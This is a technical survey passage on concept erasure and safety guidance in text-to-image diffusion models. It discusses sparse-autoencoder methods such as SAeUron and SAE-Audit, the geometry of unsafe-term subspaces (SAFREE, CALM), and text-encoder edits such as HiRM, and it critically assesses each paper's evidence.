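In the completion and fine-tuning tests, researchers use an edited model's images to judge what it retains. They can also compare its activations with the original model's, but the raw numbers are hard to interpret. An activation vector in Stable Diffusion often has more than a thousand entries, and any one entry may help generate churches, meadows and much else. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a short list of active features, each ideally representing one recognisable thing.

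### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the activation vector at one position in the picture. The encoder computes a value for every feature in a dictionary that is several times larger than x, and it keeps only the K highest values. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from them:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\right)\right),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

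ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK sets all but the K largest values to zero. The rebuilt vector is then a sum of at most K columns of W_dec, each multiplied by the value of its feature, plus the constant b. Training requires no labels and adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², usually with an extra term that keeps features from becoming permanently inactive. Since at most K features can be active at once, the network reconstructs activations most accurately when its features match patterns that recur in them.

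Suppose x has three entries, the dictionary has four features, K is 2 and the constants are zero. The four columns of W_dec, which are also the rows of W_enc, are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0). For x = (3, 0.5, 2), the encoder computes 3, 0.5, 2 and −1.4 and keeps the two largest, 3 and 2. The decoder returns (3, 0, 2), leaving an error of (0, 0.5, 0). If the first feature is usually active where there is a steeple and the third where there is sky, the position contains a steeple with strength 3 and sky with strength 2. To remove the steeple, an experimenter can set the first feature to zero, decode, and add the error back, which gives (0, 0.5, 2).

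### Features for styles, objects and nudity

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, turned this into an erasure method. They used the UnlearnCanvas benchmark's version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been fine-tuned on 20 objects in 50 styles. They trained one autoencoder for styles and one for objects, each on a different block in the second half of the U-Net, with about 32 active features at each position.

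To find the features for a concept c, they compare activations from pictures with and without it. If μ_i is the average value of feature i at a given denoising step, its score is

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(\text{with }c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{with }c)}-\frac{\mu_i(\text{without }c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{without }c)}$$

The score is the feature's share of all feature activity when the concept is present, minus its share when the concept is absent. Most features score close to zero. As the model generates an image, SAeUron checks the highest-scoring features at each position. If a feature exceeds its usual average, the method multiplies it by a negative number, which makes its activation negative. This multiplier is a chosen strength, such as −1, times the feature's average value in pictures of the concept. If that average were 2 for the steeple feature, its value would change from 3 to −6.

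The table compares SAeUron with three other methods. SalUn retrains only the weights it identifies as most relevant to the target. "Removed" is the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognised the target, and the other columns show how often the classifier still recognised what the model should keep.

| Method | Style removed (%) | Other styles (%) | Objects kept (%) | Object removed (%) | Other objects (%) | Styles kept (%) |
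|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SAeUron | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

SAeUron needed only one feature to remove each style, and the model could still draw the one remaining style after 49 of the 50 were removed at once. Objects were harder to remove, and Cywiński and Deja had to tune the number of features and the strength of the intervention for each object. The top features for "dog" often stood for parts such as ears or paws, so the model may represent a dog at this block as a collection of parts. That would help explain why SAeUron preserved only 4 percent of the neighbours of "dog" in Wang and colleagues' study, since labradors and beagles share those parts.

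For nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained another autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30,000 COCO captions and the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman". They selected features that were active for those two prompts but not for ordinary captions. After erasure, NudeNet's detections of exposed body parts on I2P fell from 743 to 18. About half of the original detections were armpits, bellies and feet, and detections of other body parts fell from 362 to 8. The quality of pictures from ordinary captions hardly changed.

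Features found with two short phrases must therefore respond to something that the varied I2P prompts also produce. They are also less likely than the directions CASE removed to be general features of people, because COCO captions describe many clothed people, while CASE had no contrasting examples for nudity. They could still be features of bare skin or posed figures, in which case removing them would also affect pictures of swimmers or dancers. Cywiński and Deja report that the method struggles to preserve concepts similar to the target and to remove abstract concepts that have no distinctive look. The difficulty with abstract concepts could matter for a category such as hate or harassment.

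### Detecting a concept is easier than steering with it

Setting a steeple feature to −6 gives the rest of the model an unusual input. An autoencoder with a ReLU never produces negative feature values in training, and the denoiser may never have received the activations that result from them. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, measured the effect by recording activations on UnlearnCanvas objects with and without this kind of steering. At a typical strength, steering spread the activations over a much wider range than the model normally produces. In their horse example, strong suppression left severe visual defects, while weaker suppression did not fully remove the horse.

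The features were nevertheless good at showing where an object was, so Cassano and colleagues used them only as detectors. Wherever a horse feature exceeds its usual average, their method replaces the whole activation vector at that position with one from a part of the same picture with no horse. The pictures came out much cleaner. The method averaged up to 95.3 percent on UnlearnCanvas, an improvement of 3.8 percent over the best earlier method for removing objects with sparse autoencoders.

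Neither the vector copying nor SAeUron's suppression isolates the causal role of the feature. Copying a vector replaces everything at that position, including shape, colour and lighting. The horse's disappearance therefore shows that the detector found the right place, but not that the model uses the feature's direction to draw horses. SAeUron's suppression does test the direction, but with a change so large that some of the effect may come from damage.

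Another difficulty is that related concepts share features. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung et al., 2026) shows that when SAeUron removes dogs in a cartoon style, it also spoils flowers in that style. Using one cartoon feature for both is an efficient way for an autoencoder to rebuild the activations, so training does not push it to separate them.

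Their alternative, SAEParate, adds a term to the training that separates concepts by label. For each picture it combines the feature values z_p from all positions p into one vector:

$$r=\sum_p \alpha_p z_p$$

The weight α_p is the share of cross-attention to the concept's words that comes from position p, so the vector mostly describes the place where those words have their effect. After scaling every such vector to length one and calling the result u, the training minimises, for each pair i and j with the same label,

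$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

This loss is small when i resembles j more than it resembles the other pictures. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss penalises close resemblance to those other pictures. The vectors formed clearer clusters, and Kim and colleagues report better removal on UnlearnCanvas with less damage, especially for combinations of an object and a style. Some of Cassano's team had gone further in *SAEmnesia*, which uses labels to tie each concept to a single feature and reports a 9.2 percent improvement for objects over the best earlier method of this kind.

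These results are useful for erasure, but they are weaker evidence of how the generator represents concepts. An ordinary autoencoder learns its features without labels, so one that matches "dog" is something of a discovery, whereas training with labels aims to produce a clean "dog" feature. SAEParate also adds a layer to its encoder, which could compute distinctions that are less simply encoded in the generator's own activations. The labels and attention weights both come from the words in the prompt, so separating the features this way ties them more closely to the concept's name.

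### Comparing a model before and after erasure

If sparse features are better for examining a model than for controlling it, one natural use is to check how erasing a concept changes them. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with versions of it that each had one of thirteen concepts erased by one of six methods. Two of the methods, SPEED and SDErasure, are from 2026. In the versions they tested, ESD-u changed everything except the cross-attention layers, and the other five methods changed only those layers.

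Their procedure, SAE-Audit, starts from pairs of prompts that differ only in the target. For example, "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" is paired with the same prompt about a dog. Prompts for an artist's style are paired with a neutral description of a realist painting, and prompts for nudity with a clothed person in a similar setting. Each concept has 20 pairs in five kinds of scene, and the researchers ran every pair from ten starting latents. They used three kinds of scene to find features, one to adjust the procedure and one for the final test.

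They kept a case only if the original model drew the cat for the cat prompt but not for the dog prompt, and the edited model no longer drew it for the cat prompt. In about a fifth of all cases, the edited model still drew the target. Mainly for this reason, 11 of the 78 combinations of concept and method had too few usable cases, including 7 of the 13 that used SPEED.

Shi and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on the original model's activations and then applied them to both models, so that a given feature means the same thing in each. For every feature they calculated the average difference between the target prompts and their counterparts. If this difference is μ_N in the original model and μ_E in the edited one, the part that survives is

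$$R=\frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N},\quad\text{limited to values between 0 and 1}$$

A feature that is 2.0 higher for cats than for dogs in the original model and 0.3 higher after erasure has an R of 0.15. Among features that reliably distinguished cats in the original model, erasure most weakened those with a low R.

To test whether these features matter, the researchers set a few dozen of them to their values from the original model while the edited model generated scenes from the test group. The weights, the prompt and the starting latent stayed the same. As a control, they assigned the same values to randomly chosen features. The table gives the percentage of test pictures in which a detector found the target after they restored the weakened features. A dash means there were too few usable cases.

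| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74 | 10 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 81 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | 81 |
| Truck | 96 | 79 | 62 | 71 | 34 | 80 |
| Fire hydrant | 69 | 18 | 92 | 100 | 56 | 69 |
| Nudity | 71 | 48 | 59 | 74 | 77 | – |
| Van Gogh | 12 | 0 | 15 | – | – | – |
| Monet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seurat | 94 | 55 | 78 | – | 91 | 81 |
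| Kirchner | 5 | 0 | 6 | – | 6 | 15 |
| Pikachu | 9 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 6 | 25 |
| ASICS logo | 9 | 0 | 27 | – | 0 | 3 |
| Stormtrooper | 78 | 50 | 35 | – | 31 | – |
| Spider-Man | 24 | 4 | 55 | – | 3 | 33 |

With random features, the rate was at most 14 percent, except for bicycles after SDErasure, where it was 44 percent. After ESD-x had erased nudity, the detector found nudity in 71 percent of pictures when the weakened features were restored and in 6 percent when random ones were restored.

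Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered if the selected features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and pass a statistical test. By this standard, objects and nudity were recovered in 26 of 28 combinations, but artists' styles and copyrighted characters or logos in only 14 of 39. UCE had the most recoveries, with 9 of 13 concepts, while ESD-u, which alters the layers outside cross-attention, had only 5 of 13. The pattern fits the idea that edits to cross-attention steer a model away from a concept it can still draw.

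### How firm the pattern is

The percentages in the table are probably too high. Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing which layers to examine, and for each combination the table reports whichever rule did better on the test pictures. The numbers of pictures are also small. After ESD-x, nudity returned in 12 of 17 pictures (71 percent) with the better rule and in 8 (47 percent) with the other. Some earlier results on the test scenes had also influenced the design, so the researchers describe the whole comparison as exploratory.

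They then fixed the procedure and ran a new test on cats after UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15 percent) with the selected features and in none with random ones. That rate is far below the 76 percent in the table, and the difference falls short of the researchers' own 20-point threshold. In a small trial on a fast version of FLUX.1, with a dog breed as the target and a different erasure method, the selected features gave 11 detections in 48 and the random ones gave 8. This trial doesn't justify concluding that the pattern carries over to newer models.

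The detectors can also respond to fragments. Some pictures that counted as cats contained cat fur but no cat. For bicycles, several pictures got perfect scores even though repeated bicycle frames had replaced the person the prompt asked for. Three people judged a sample of the cat pictures made after UCE and found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 pictures with the selected features and in 1 of 20 with random ones. So the effect is real for this one combination, though weaker than the detector's scores suggest.

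Seurat looks like an exception among the artists, mainly because of his dots. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting" to the detector's list, the rate for Seurat fell from 94 to 19 percent in pictures from the model erased with ESD-x, but only from 88 to 75 percent in the original model's pictures. The features had brought back a dotted surface more than anything specific to Seurat.

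The low scores for other artists don't show that their styles are gone. The detector for Monet recognised his style in fewer than half of the original model's pictures, so it would have missed many successful recoveries. The researchers also tried adding the average difference between the activations for target and counterpart prompts, without selecting any features. This brought back some of the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, and across all the styles it scored 37 percent, against 24 percent for the selected features with the same layers. A style may involve small changes to very many features, in which case a few dozen cannot reproduce it, and a failure with one direction doesn't rule out success with another.

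The erasure may not have weakened the selected features directly. Each model generated its own picture from noise, and a cat feature has nothing to respond to when the edited model is drawing an empty pavement. For cats erased with UCE, Shi and colleagues repeated the measurement with identical latents, time steps and text in both models. Some features were still weaker in the edited model, but only about a quarter of the features selected this time had also been selected before. They did not test whether restoring the newly selected features would bring cats back.

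Choosing weakened features made some difference. Under one of the two rules for choosing layers, restoring weakened features made the target appear in 22 percent of pictures, compared with 4 percent for features whose difference had survived the erasure. But bringing the target back doesn't require knowing which features the erasure weakened. In a direct comparison on cats after UCE, features selected by SAeUron's score led to 21 detections in 48 pictures, and those selected for having weakened led to 8.

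The most serious limit is that the direction comes from the original model, so when the edited model draws a cat, the information about cats may have come from the direction. The random control rules out that any disturbance of that kind would bring the target back. Features for a different concept also failed, producing the target in only 4 percent of pictures. Both controls show that the direction carries something specific to the target, as we would expect if it supplied the content. Shi and colleagues say that their audit measures how the edited model responds to a supplied direction and does not settle how much the model has retained.

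Still, a direction is only a list of numbers, the same at every position and for every prompt. It doesn't specify where the cat should sit or how its legs should bend, so the edited model must supply those details. The mechanism for turning such a signal into a cat must therefore have survived the erasure, at least in the pictures where people recognised one. The experiment doesn't show whether that mechanism could ever become active without an outside signal.

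### Whether these features depend on the name

SAE-Audit cannot separate the content from the word, because its matched prompts differ only in that word, like the prompts for the invented church probe. The test scenes are new, but their prompts still name the target. Shi and colleagues did find that the direction can produce the target when the prompt leaves it out. The denoiser can therefore respond to the direction without the word in its text input, though the direction may just copy what the word would have contributed.

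Cywiński and Deja have more direct evidence, because they took feature values from the empty-prompt run of classifier-free guidance. They used two features for each of the 20 objects and identified the object by comparing the values with those of labelled examples. This worked well at most steps, and when they used the full set of features, accuracy improved as the picture emerged. Since the empty-prompt run does not receive the object's name, the features must have responded to what was already in the latent. But 40 randomly chosen features also did much better than guessing, so the information was not confined to features that stand for particular objects. A classifier applied to the noisy latent itself might also have done well.

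The nudity result also suggests that the features follow the concept rather than particular wording, since features found with two explicit phrases worked across thousands of differently worded prompts. Wang and colleagues' indirect prompts suggest the opposite, because SAeUron still left the target in 27.6 percent of the pictures. When a prompt about a jockey produces a horse, the horse features may be inactive, in which case they follow the word more than the animal. Or they may be active, but suppressing them may not be enough to remove the horse, which is plausible given how poorly these features work for steering.

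An experimenter could test this by recording the horse features while the model generates images from prompts about jockeys, then comparing the images that contain a horse with those that don't. Until someone does this, a feature found with named prompts counts as independent of the name only in a limited sense. It can respond to visible content when the text input is empty, but the researchers chose it because it was active when the name was present. A model could have other features for the same content that this selection method would miss.

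## Whether unsafe content forms a single direction

A feature chosen for horses may miss some horses, and the problem is greater when one signal must cover all unsafe content. Two common safeguards each use a single list of words to describe unsafe content and apply that description to every prompt. This should work well if nudity, violence, hate and other unsafe content share a component inside the model, because a safeguard could then find and remove all of them along one direction or in one small subspace.

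### Two safeguards that reuse one signal

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) extends classifier-free guidance. Schramowski and colleagues wrote a single text of 20 words and phrases, including "hate", "violence", "nudity" and "theft". At each step the denoiser makes an extra noise prediction with this text as its prompt. If c_S is the embedding of the unsafe text, the sampling program uses

$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\mu\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right)\right]$$

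The method subtracts the difference in the inner brackets, which is what the unsafe text would add to the picture. The weight μ has a separate value for each number in the latent, and is zero wherever a comparison of the two predictions suggests that the prompt is not moving the picture towards the unsafe text.

At four increasing strengths, SLD cut the share of I2P pictures that the detectors flagged from 39 percent to 29, 19, 13 and 9 percent. The rate fell in all seven categories, so one text can act on all of them. That does not show that the text corresponds to a single direction, because the denoiser recomputes the difference for each latent, and the same 20 phrases may push a portrait and a street scene in different directions.

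SAFREE, which Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, introduced, does use fixed directions. It works mainly on the text embedding. The operator lists some unsafe phrases, and their embeddings become the columns of a matrix C. The matrix

$$P_C=C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

projects any vector onto the subspace that these phrases span. To find the risky tokens in a prompt, the method leaves out one token at a time, averages the others, and measures how far this average lies from the unsafe subspace. If leaving out a token makes the distance noticeably larger than usual, that token was drawing the prompt towards the subspace. SAFREE then replaces its vector p with

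$$p_{\text{safe}}=P_I\,(I-P_C)\,p$$

The factor I − P_C removes the part of p inside the unsafe subspace. If the unsafe subspace were the first axis of a plane, (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The matrix P_I then projects the result onto the span of the averages from the previous step, which keeps it close to the rest of the prompt. In the published formula, the model uses the new vectors for five to nine denoising steps, depending on how much the projection changed the prompt. SAFREE also weakens some features inside the denoiser.

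On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE reduced the nudity rate on I2P from 17.8 to 3.4 percent, while SLD at its strongest setting reduced it to 11.5 percent. But nudity is only one of seven categories, and an operator who wants to block them all has to put them into one subspace.

### Seven categories of thirty terms

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, examine whether such a subspace can work. They distinguish two requirements. The subspace must capture unsafe terms, including ones not used to build it (coverage), and removing it must leave harmless terms largely unchanged (selectivity).

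A language model wrote 30 words or short phrases for each of the seven I2P categories, such as "robbery" for illegal activity and "riot" for violence. The researchers turned each into a single vector of 768 numbers with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span a subspace, the coverage of a set of vectors x is

$$\mathrm{Cov}=\text{average of }\frac{\lVert U^{\top}x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

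This is the average share of a vector's squared length that lies inside the subspace.

To compare two subspaces, the researchers used principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. The next is the smallest angle between lines perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Two identical subspaces have angles of zero, and two perpendicular ones have angles of 90 degrees. Averaging the squared cosines of these angles gives an overlap between zero and one:

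| Subspaces compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Different unsafe categories | 0.028 |
| Unrelated harmless categories | 0.021 |
| Different groups of dog breeds | 0.076 |
| Random subspaces (expected) | 0.010 |

The unsafe categories overlap only slightly more than unrelated harmless ones, and much less than groups of dog breeds do. Park and colleagues conclude that pooling the categories does not isolate a common component.

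However, they centred the vectors for this test, subtracting each category's average before finding its subspace. This removes anything that all 30 terms in a category share, including any "unsafe" direction present equally in every unsafe term. The test shows that terms for hate differ from one another in other ways than terms for violence do, but it can't show whether hate and violence have something in common. Centring may also explain why even the dog breeds overlap so little.

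The researchers next built a subspace from six categories and measured how well it covered the seventh. Coverage of the seventh stayed far below coverage of the other six, even when they added dimensions. This is a problem for SAFREE, because its operator cannot list every kind of harm. But the comparison favours the six, because the researchers measured their coverage on the same terms they had used to build the subspace. New terms from those six categories would probably also have scored lower. The researchers do not describe a matching test with harmless categories.

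They also checked whether two separate samples of terms from one category give the same subspace. Agreement improved with larger samples, and unsafe categories behaved much like harmless ones. The published description gives the largest samples 20 terms each, but two separate samples of that size would need 40 terms and the list has only 30, so the description must be wrong somewhere.

### How many directions the terms fill

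A set of vectors can spread evenly over many directions or lie mostly along a few. The effective rank expresses this as a number. If p_j is the share of the vectors' total squared length along the jth direction from singular value decomposition, then

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\left(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\right)$$

Ten equal shares give an effective rank of 10. If one direction has nearly everything, the value is close to one.

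Park and colleagues report an effective rank of about 22 for a single category and 187 for all seven together. They infer that a safeguard would have to remove a great many directions to cover unsafe terms. Both results depend heavily on the length of the lists, because 30 centred vectors can't have an effective rank above 29, and 210 can't have one above 209. A set of 210 random vectors would have an effective rank of about 182. The paper lacks a control, since it gives no effective rank for 210 harmless terms from seven unrelated subjects. If that were also about 187, the result would not be specific to unsafe content.

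The two figures are also inconsistent. The pooled set varies within each of the seven categories and between the category averages, and the differences between those averages fill at most six dimensions. Under the formula above, the effective rank of the whole cannot exceed the sum of the effective ranks of its parts, but 187 is more than 7 × 22 + 6 = 160. The researchers may have calculated the two figures differently. Either way, 187 is weak support for the claim that unsafe content is unusually scattered.

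### Why a classifier can succeed where a small subspace fails

Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same vectors to separate unsafe terms from everyday ones such as "mountain", "cup" and "pizza". It identified 94.5 percent of the unsafe terms that it had not seen in training. A linear classifier relies on a single direction, so one direction was enough to recognise nearly all of these terms, which seems to contradict the poor coverage.

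A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose each term is represented by only three numbers. The two terms for violence are (1, 3, 0) and (1, −3, 0), and the two for hate are (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3). Four harmless terms are the same except that their first number is −1. A classifier that checks the sign of the first number classifies all eight correctly.

Every vector has a squared length of 10, and the first number contributes only 1, so the direction that identifies unsafe terms perfectly accounts for just 10 percent of the squared length. The best single direction by this measure accounts for 45 percent, and the best plane accounts for 90 percent. But that plane consists of the second and third axes, which have nothing to do with safety. Removing it would turn every unsafe term into (1, 0, 0) and every harmless one into (−1, 0, 0), erasing all meaning except the difference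 between safe and unsafe.

The other two tests would also miss the common direction, which is the first axis, even though deleting that axis alone would make the unsafe terms identical to the harmless ones. After centring, violence varies only along the second axis and hate only along the third, so their overlap is zero. A two-dimensional subspace built from the violence terms covers all of violence and 10 percent of hate.

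Coverage measures where most of a vector's length lies, while a classifier needs only a consistent difference, however small. So poor coverage does not rule out a direction that all unsafe terms share. The classifier does not prove that one exists either, because it could have added up seven unrelated directions, one for each category. Training it on six categories and testing it on the seventh would help decide between these possibilities, but Park and colleagues do not report that test.

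The classifier wrongly flagged 27.0 percent of harmless terms from subjects close to unsafe ones, including combat sports, military history, action films, emergency medicine and butchery, compared with 3.4 percent of everyday terms. A safeguard that used this classifier's boundary would interfere with pictures of surgeons, museum exhibits and boxing matches.

A few of these errors come from overlap in the word lists. "Bleeding" is on both the self-harm list and the harmless medical list, and "skinning" is listed as both shocking content and butchery, so a classifier that receives only the word can't get both right. Other errors may come from the training. The harmless examples were so far from violence or illness that the rule "unpleasant or dramatic" would have been enough to separate them from the unsafe ones. A classifier trained with medical and sporting terms among its harmless examples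 might flag fewer such terms.

Projection had a similar effect. The researchers removed a pooled unsafe subspace from the vectors and counted how many of each term's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. Unsafe terms lost the most neighbours, followed by terms from nearby subjects and then everyday terms. Both harmless groups lost more neighbours when more dimensions were removed. The order was the same with a T5 encoder and with the larger CLIP encoder that SDXL uses. This is the most convincing part of the analysis because it measures what an edit like SAFREE's does to harmless meanings and doesn't depend on the effective rank.

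### Moving each prompt towards a harmless counterpart

CALM, the safeguard that Park and colleagues propose, replaces deletion with a move towards a related harmless meaning. Each of the 210 unsafe terms has a partner, such as "fire safety" for "arson" or "document review" for "forgery". For a prompt with vector x, an unsafe term u and its partner b, CALM computes

$$m=\cos(x,u)-\cos(x,b)$$

which is positive if the prompt is closer to the unsafe term. It combines the 30 values in each category into a score that gives most weight to the highest ones, and selects up to three categories with positive scores. If there are none, it leaves the prompt alone.

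For each selected category, CALM averages the differences between the unsafe terms and their partners and scales the result to length one. This gives a direction q that points from harmless to unsafe. With a single active category, it changes a token's vector h to

$$h^{*}=h-\left(q\cdot h+0.05\,\lVert h\rVert\right)q$$

whenever the number in round brackets is positive. A projection would stop when nothing was left along q, whereas CALM goes slightly past that point, to the harmless side. For a vector of length 10 with q·h = 2, it subtracts 2.5 and leaves −0.5. The rule also applies to a token with no component along q at all, which it moves by 5 percent of its length. Once a category is active, the correction can therefore affect words that have nothing to do with the harm.

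CALM makes a second correction in the first 30 percent of denoising steps. The denoiser predicts the noise once for the unsafe terms and once for their partners, and CALM treats the difference between the two predictions as an unsafe direction at each position in the latent. It then subtracts any part of the prompt's guidance that points in that direction.

On 379 I2P prompts, CALM lowered Stable Diffusion 1.4's average unsafe rate across the seven categories from 37.8 to 15.9 percent, as judged by a vision-language model. On three collections of prompts designed to defeat safeguards, it lowered the nudity rate from 80–96 percent to 8–18 percent, compared with 28–60 percent for SAFREE. On a separate collection covering 20 kinds of harm, the unsafe rate was 11.5 percent for CALM, 18.0 percent for SLD and 20.5 percent for SAFREE. That test had only 200 pictures per method, so CALM's lead over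 SLD amounts to 13 fewer unsafe pictures (23 against 36).

An ablation on small samples of 30 prompts compared CALM with projection away from one pooled subspace. Nudity got through in 46 percent of cases with the pooled version and 7 percent with CALM. With CALM's text correction alone, the rate was 10 percent, so most of the gain came from the change to the text. Choosing a few categories did not explain the gain, because when the researchers allowed all seven to be active, the rate was again 7 percent and pictures matched their prompts about as well.

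CALM also worked about as well with a quarter of its word pairs, or seven or eight per category. Such short lists should have given unreliable directions if unsafe meanings were as scattered as the coverage tests suggest. CALM probably avoided this problem because it uses the average difference between unsafe and harmless terms, which centring removes. Its results are evidence against a single pooled subspace, but they are consistent with each category having its own usable direction.

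It is less certain how well CALM protects harmless prompts. For ordinary captions, the standard scores for picture quality and agreement with the prompt hardly changed. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that these scores can miss a lot. One method that retrains the text encoder did well on both, yet it lost 6.2 percent on a test based on specific questions about each picture, such as how many objects it shows and in what colours. For prompts about food, the loss was 13 percent. Park and colleagues did not run this test on CALM. They show examples of medical and sporting pictures but give no rates for them, although they designed the method partly to protect such prompts.

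### The text embedding and the denoiser

All of these geometric results concern text embeddings, mostly of isolated words. Park and colleagues did not apply their analysis to the denoiser's activations, but they call that a natural next step. The denoiser's geometry could be different. "Battlefield" and "car crash" may lie far apart in CLIP's space and still lead to pictures with the same wounds, which the denoiser could represent in the same way for both. The denoiser could also separate things that the text encoder places together, as it did with several of the animals in SDXL.

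Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, studied the denoiser more directly by comparing how different unsafe texts change its noise predictions. They ran SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the keywords for one category at a time, then with the keywords for all categories together. The table gives the percentage of harmful pictures from 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts.

| Keywords that SLD steers away from | Sexual prompts (%) | Violent prompts (%) |
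|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

Steering away from sexual content nearly eliminated it, while steering away from hate or violence hardly reduced it. If all unsafe content lay along one direction in the noise predictions, any of these keywords should have worked. For violent prompts, steering away from any of the categories did work, which suggests some overlap, though the detectors may be partly responsible. The researchers used NudeNet for the sexual prompts and the much broader Q16 for the violent ones, so a generally milder picture could pass Q16 but not NudeNet.

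Combining all the keywords was far worse for sexual prompts than using only the right ones. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to directions that partly cancel. The text encoder could also be responsible, if a long list dilutes each word before the text reaches the denoiser. The penalty was smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer model, with rates of 18.2 percent for all keywords and 7.8 percent for the sexual ones. To address the problem, Xiang and colleagues choose, at every step, the category whose guidance direction is closest to the prompt's. This lowered SLD's harmful rate on I2P from 12.7 to 10.2 percent. Like CALM, the method still defines each category by words.

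Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, removed a single unsafe direction from the text input of a generator that they had trained without any pictures flagged as unsafe. This did not lower the unsafe rate on their test prompts, which was 15.6 percent before the removal and 16.8 percent after it. They conclude that the remaining problem lies in the generator itself. The result alone does not establish this, because it would also be expected if the text input carried unsafe content along several directions.

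Some researchers assume that a single direction exists inside the generator. *Pulling The REINS* (2026) looks for a layer of a video model in which one direction separates safe from unsafe results. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) averages the differences between activations for matched safe and unsafe prompts. But this average gives a direction whether or not the categories of unsafe content share one. If seven categories had perpendicular directions of equal length, removing their average direction would remove only a seventh of each one's squared length.

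The difference between the average unsafe point and the average safe point can be close to zero even when the two groups are plainly different. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives an artificial example in which the unsafe points form a horizontal oval and the safe points form a vertical one with the same centre. Adding the difference between the averages to an unsafe point then changes almost nothing.

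## Defences that act on the picture side of the model

SAFREE, CALM and Safe Latent Diffusion all depend on someone writing a good list of unsafe words. A defence that recognised unsafe content in the picture itself would not need the list, and could handle prompts nobody had anticipated. Three of four defences from 2026 still use words to define what they remove, although researchers present all four as working with representations, example pictures or signals in the unfinished picture.

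*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) introduced the HiRM method. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduced TICoE, which erases a concept using both text and example pictures. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee) adds a small network that sets how strongly to intervene in an unfinished picture. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR) for FLUX.1.

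| Defence | What identifies the concept | What changes | Does wording matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiRM | Its name or a list of words | Weights of the text encoder | Yes |
| TICoE | Varied descriptions, and pictures generated from its name | Weights of the U-Net | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | An unsafe text, while a picture probe helps set the strength | Predicted noise, during generation | Partly |
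| UVR | Patches of two unsafe pictures | Activations in the transformer, during generation | Only when making the two pictures |

### HiRM edits the text encoder

The "high-level representations" in HiRM's name are the outputs of CLIP's text encoder, so the method does not act on the picture side at all. It builds on Basu and colleagues' finding that the first self-attention layer of that encoder is a useful place to intervene. Lee and colleagues pass the concept's name through the encoder and take the output h_i of the last of its 12 blocks at each token position i. They choose a target vector y_i for each position and then adjust only the first block, minimising

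$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

where T is the number of positions. In one version, the targets point in random directions. In the other, they are the outputs for a substitute, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". Nudity has no obvious substitute, so the researchers take the outputs for a prompt about nudity and subtract the difference between prompts that mention nudity and the same prompts without the mention.

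Setting the target in the last block reduces nudity while largely preserving how well images match ordinary captions. When Lee and colleagues instead pushed the first block's own output in random directions, nudity on a subset of I2P fell from 24.8 to 0.8 percent, but the CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187. With the target in the last block, nudity fell to 2.5 percent and the CLIP score only to 0.301.

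The substitute version of HiRM cut the rate of detected nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 17.8 to 0.7 percent on the full I2P prompt set. On sets of prompts designed to get past safeguards, it cut the rate from 68–96 percent to 0–19 percent.

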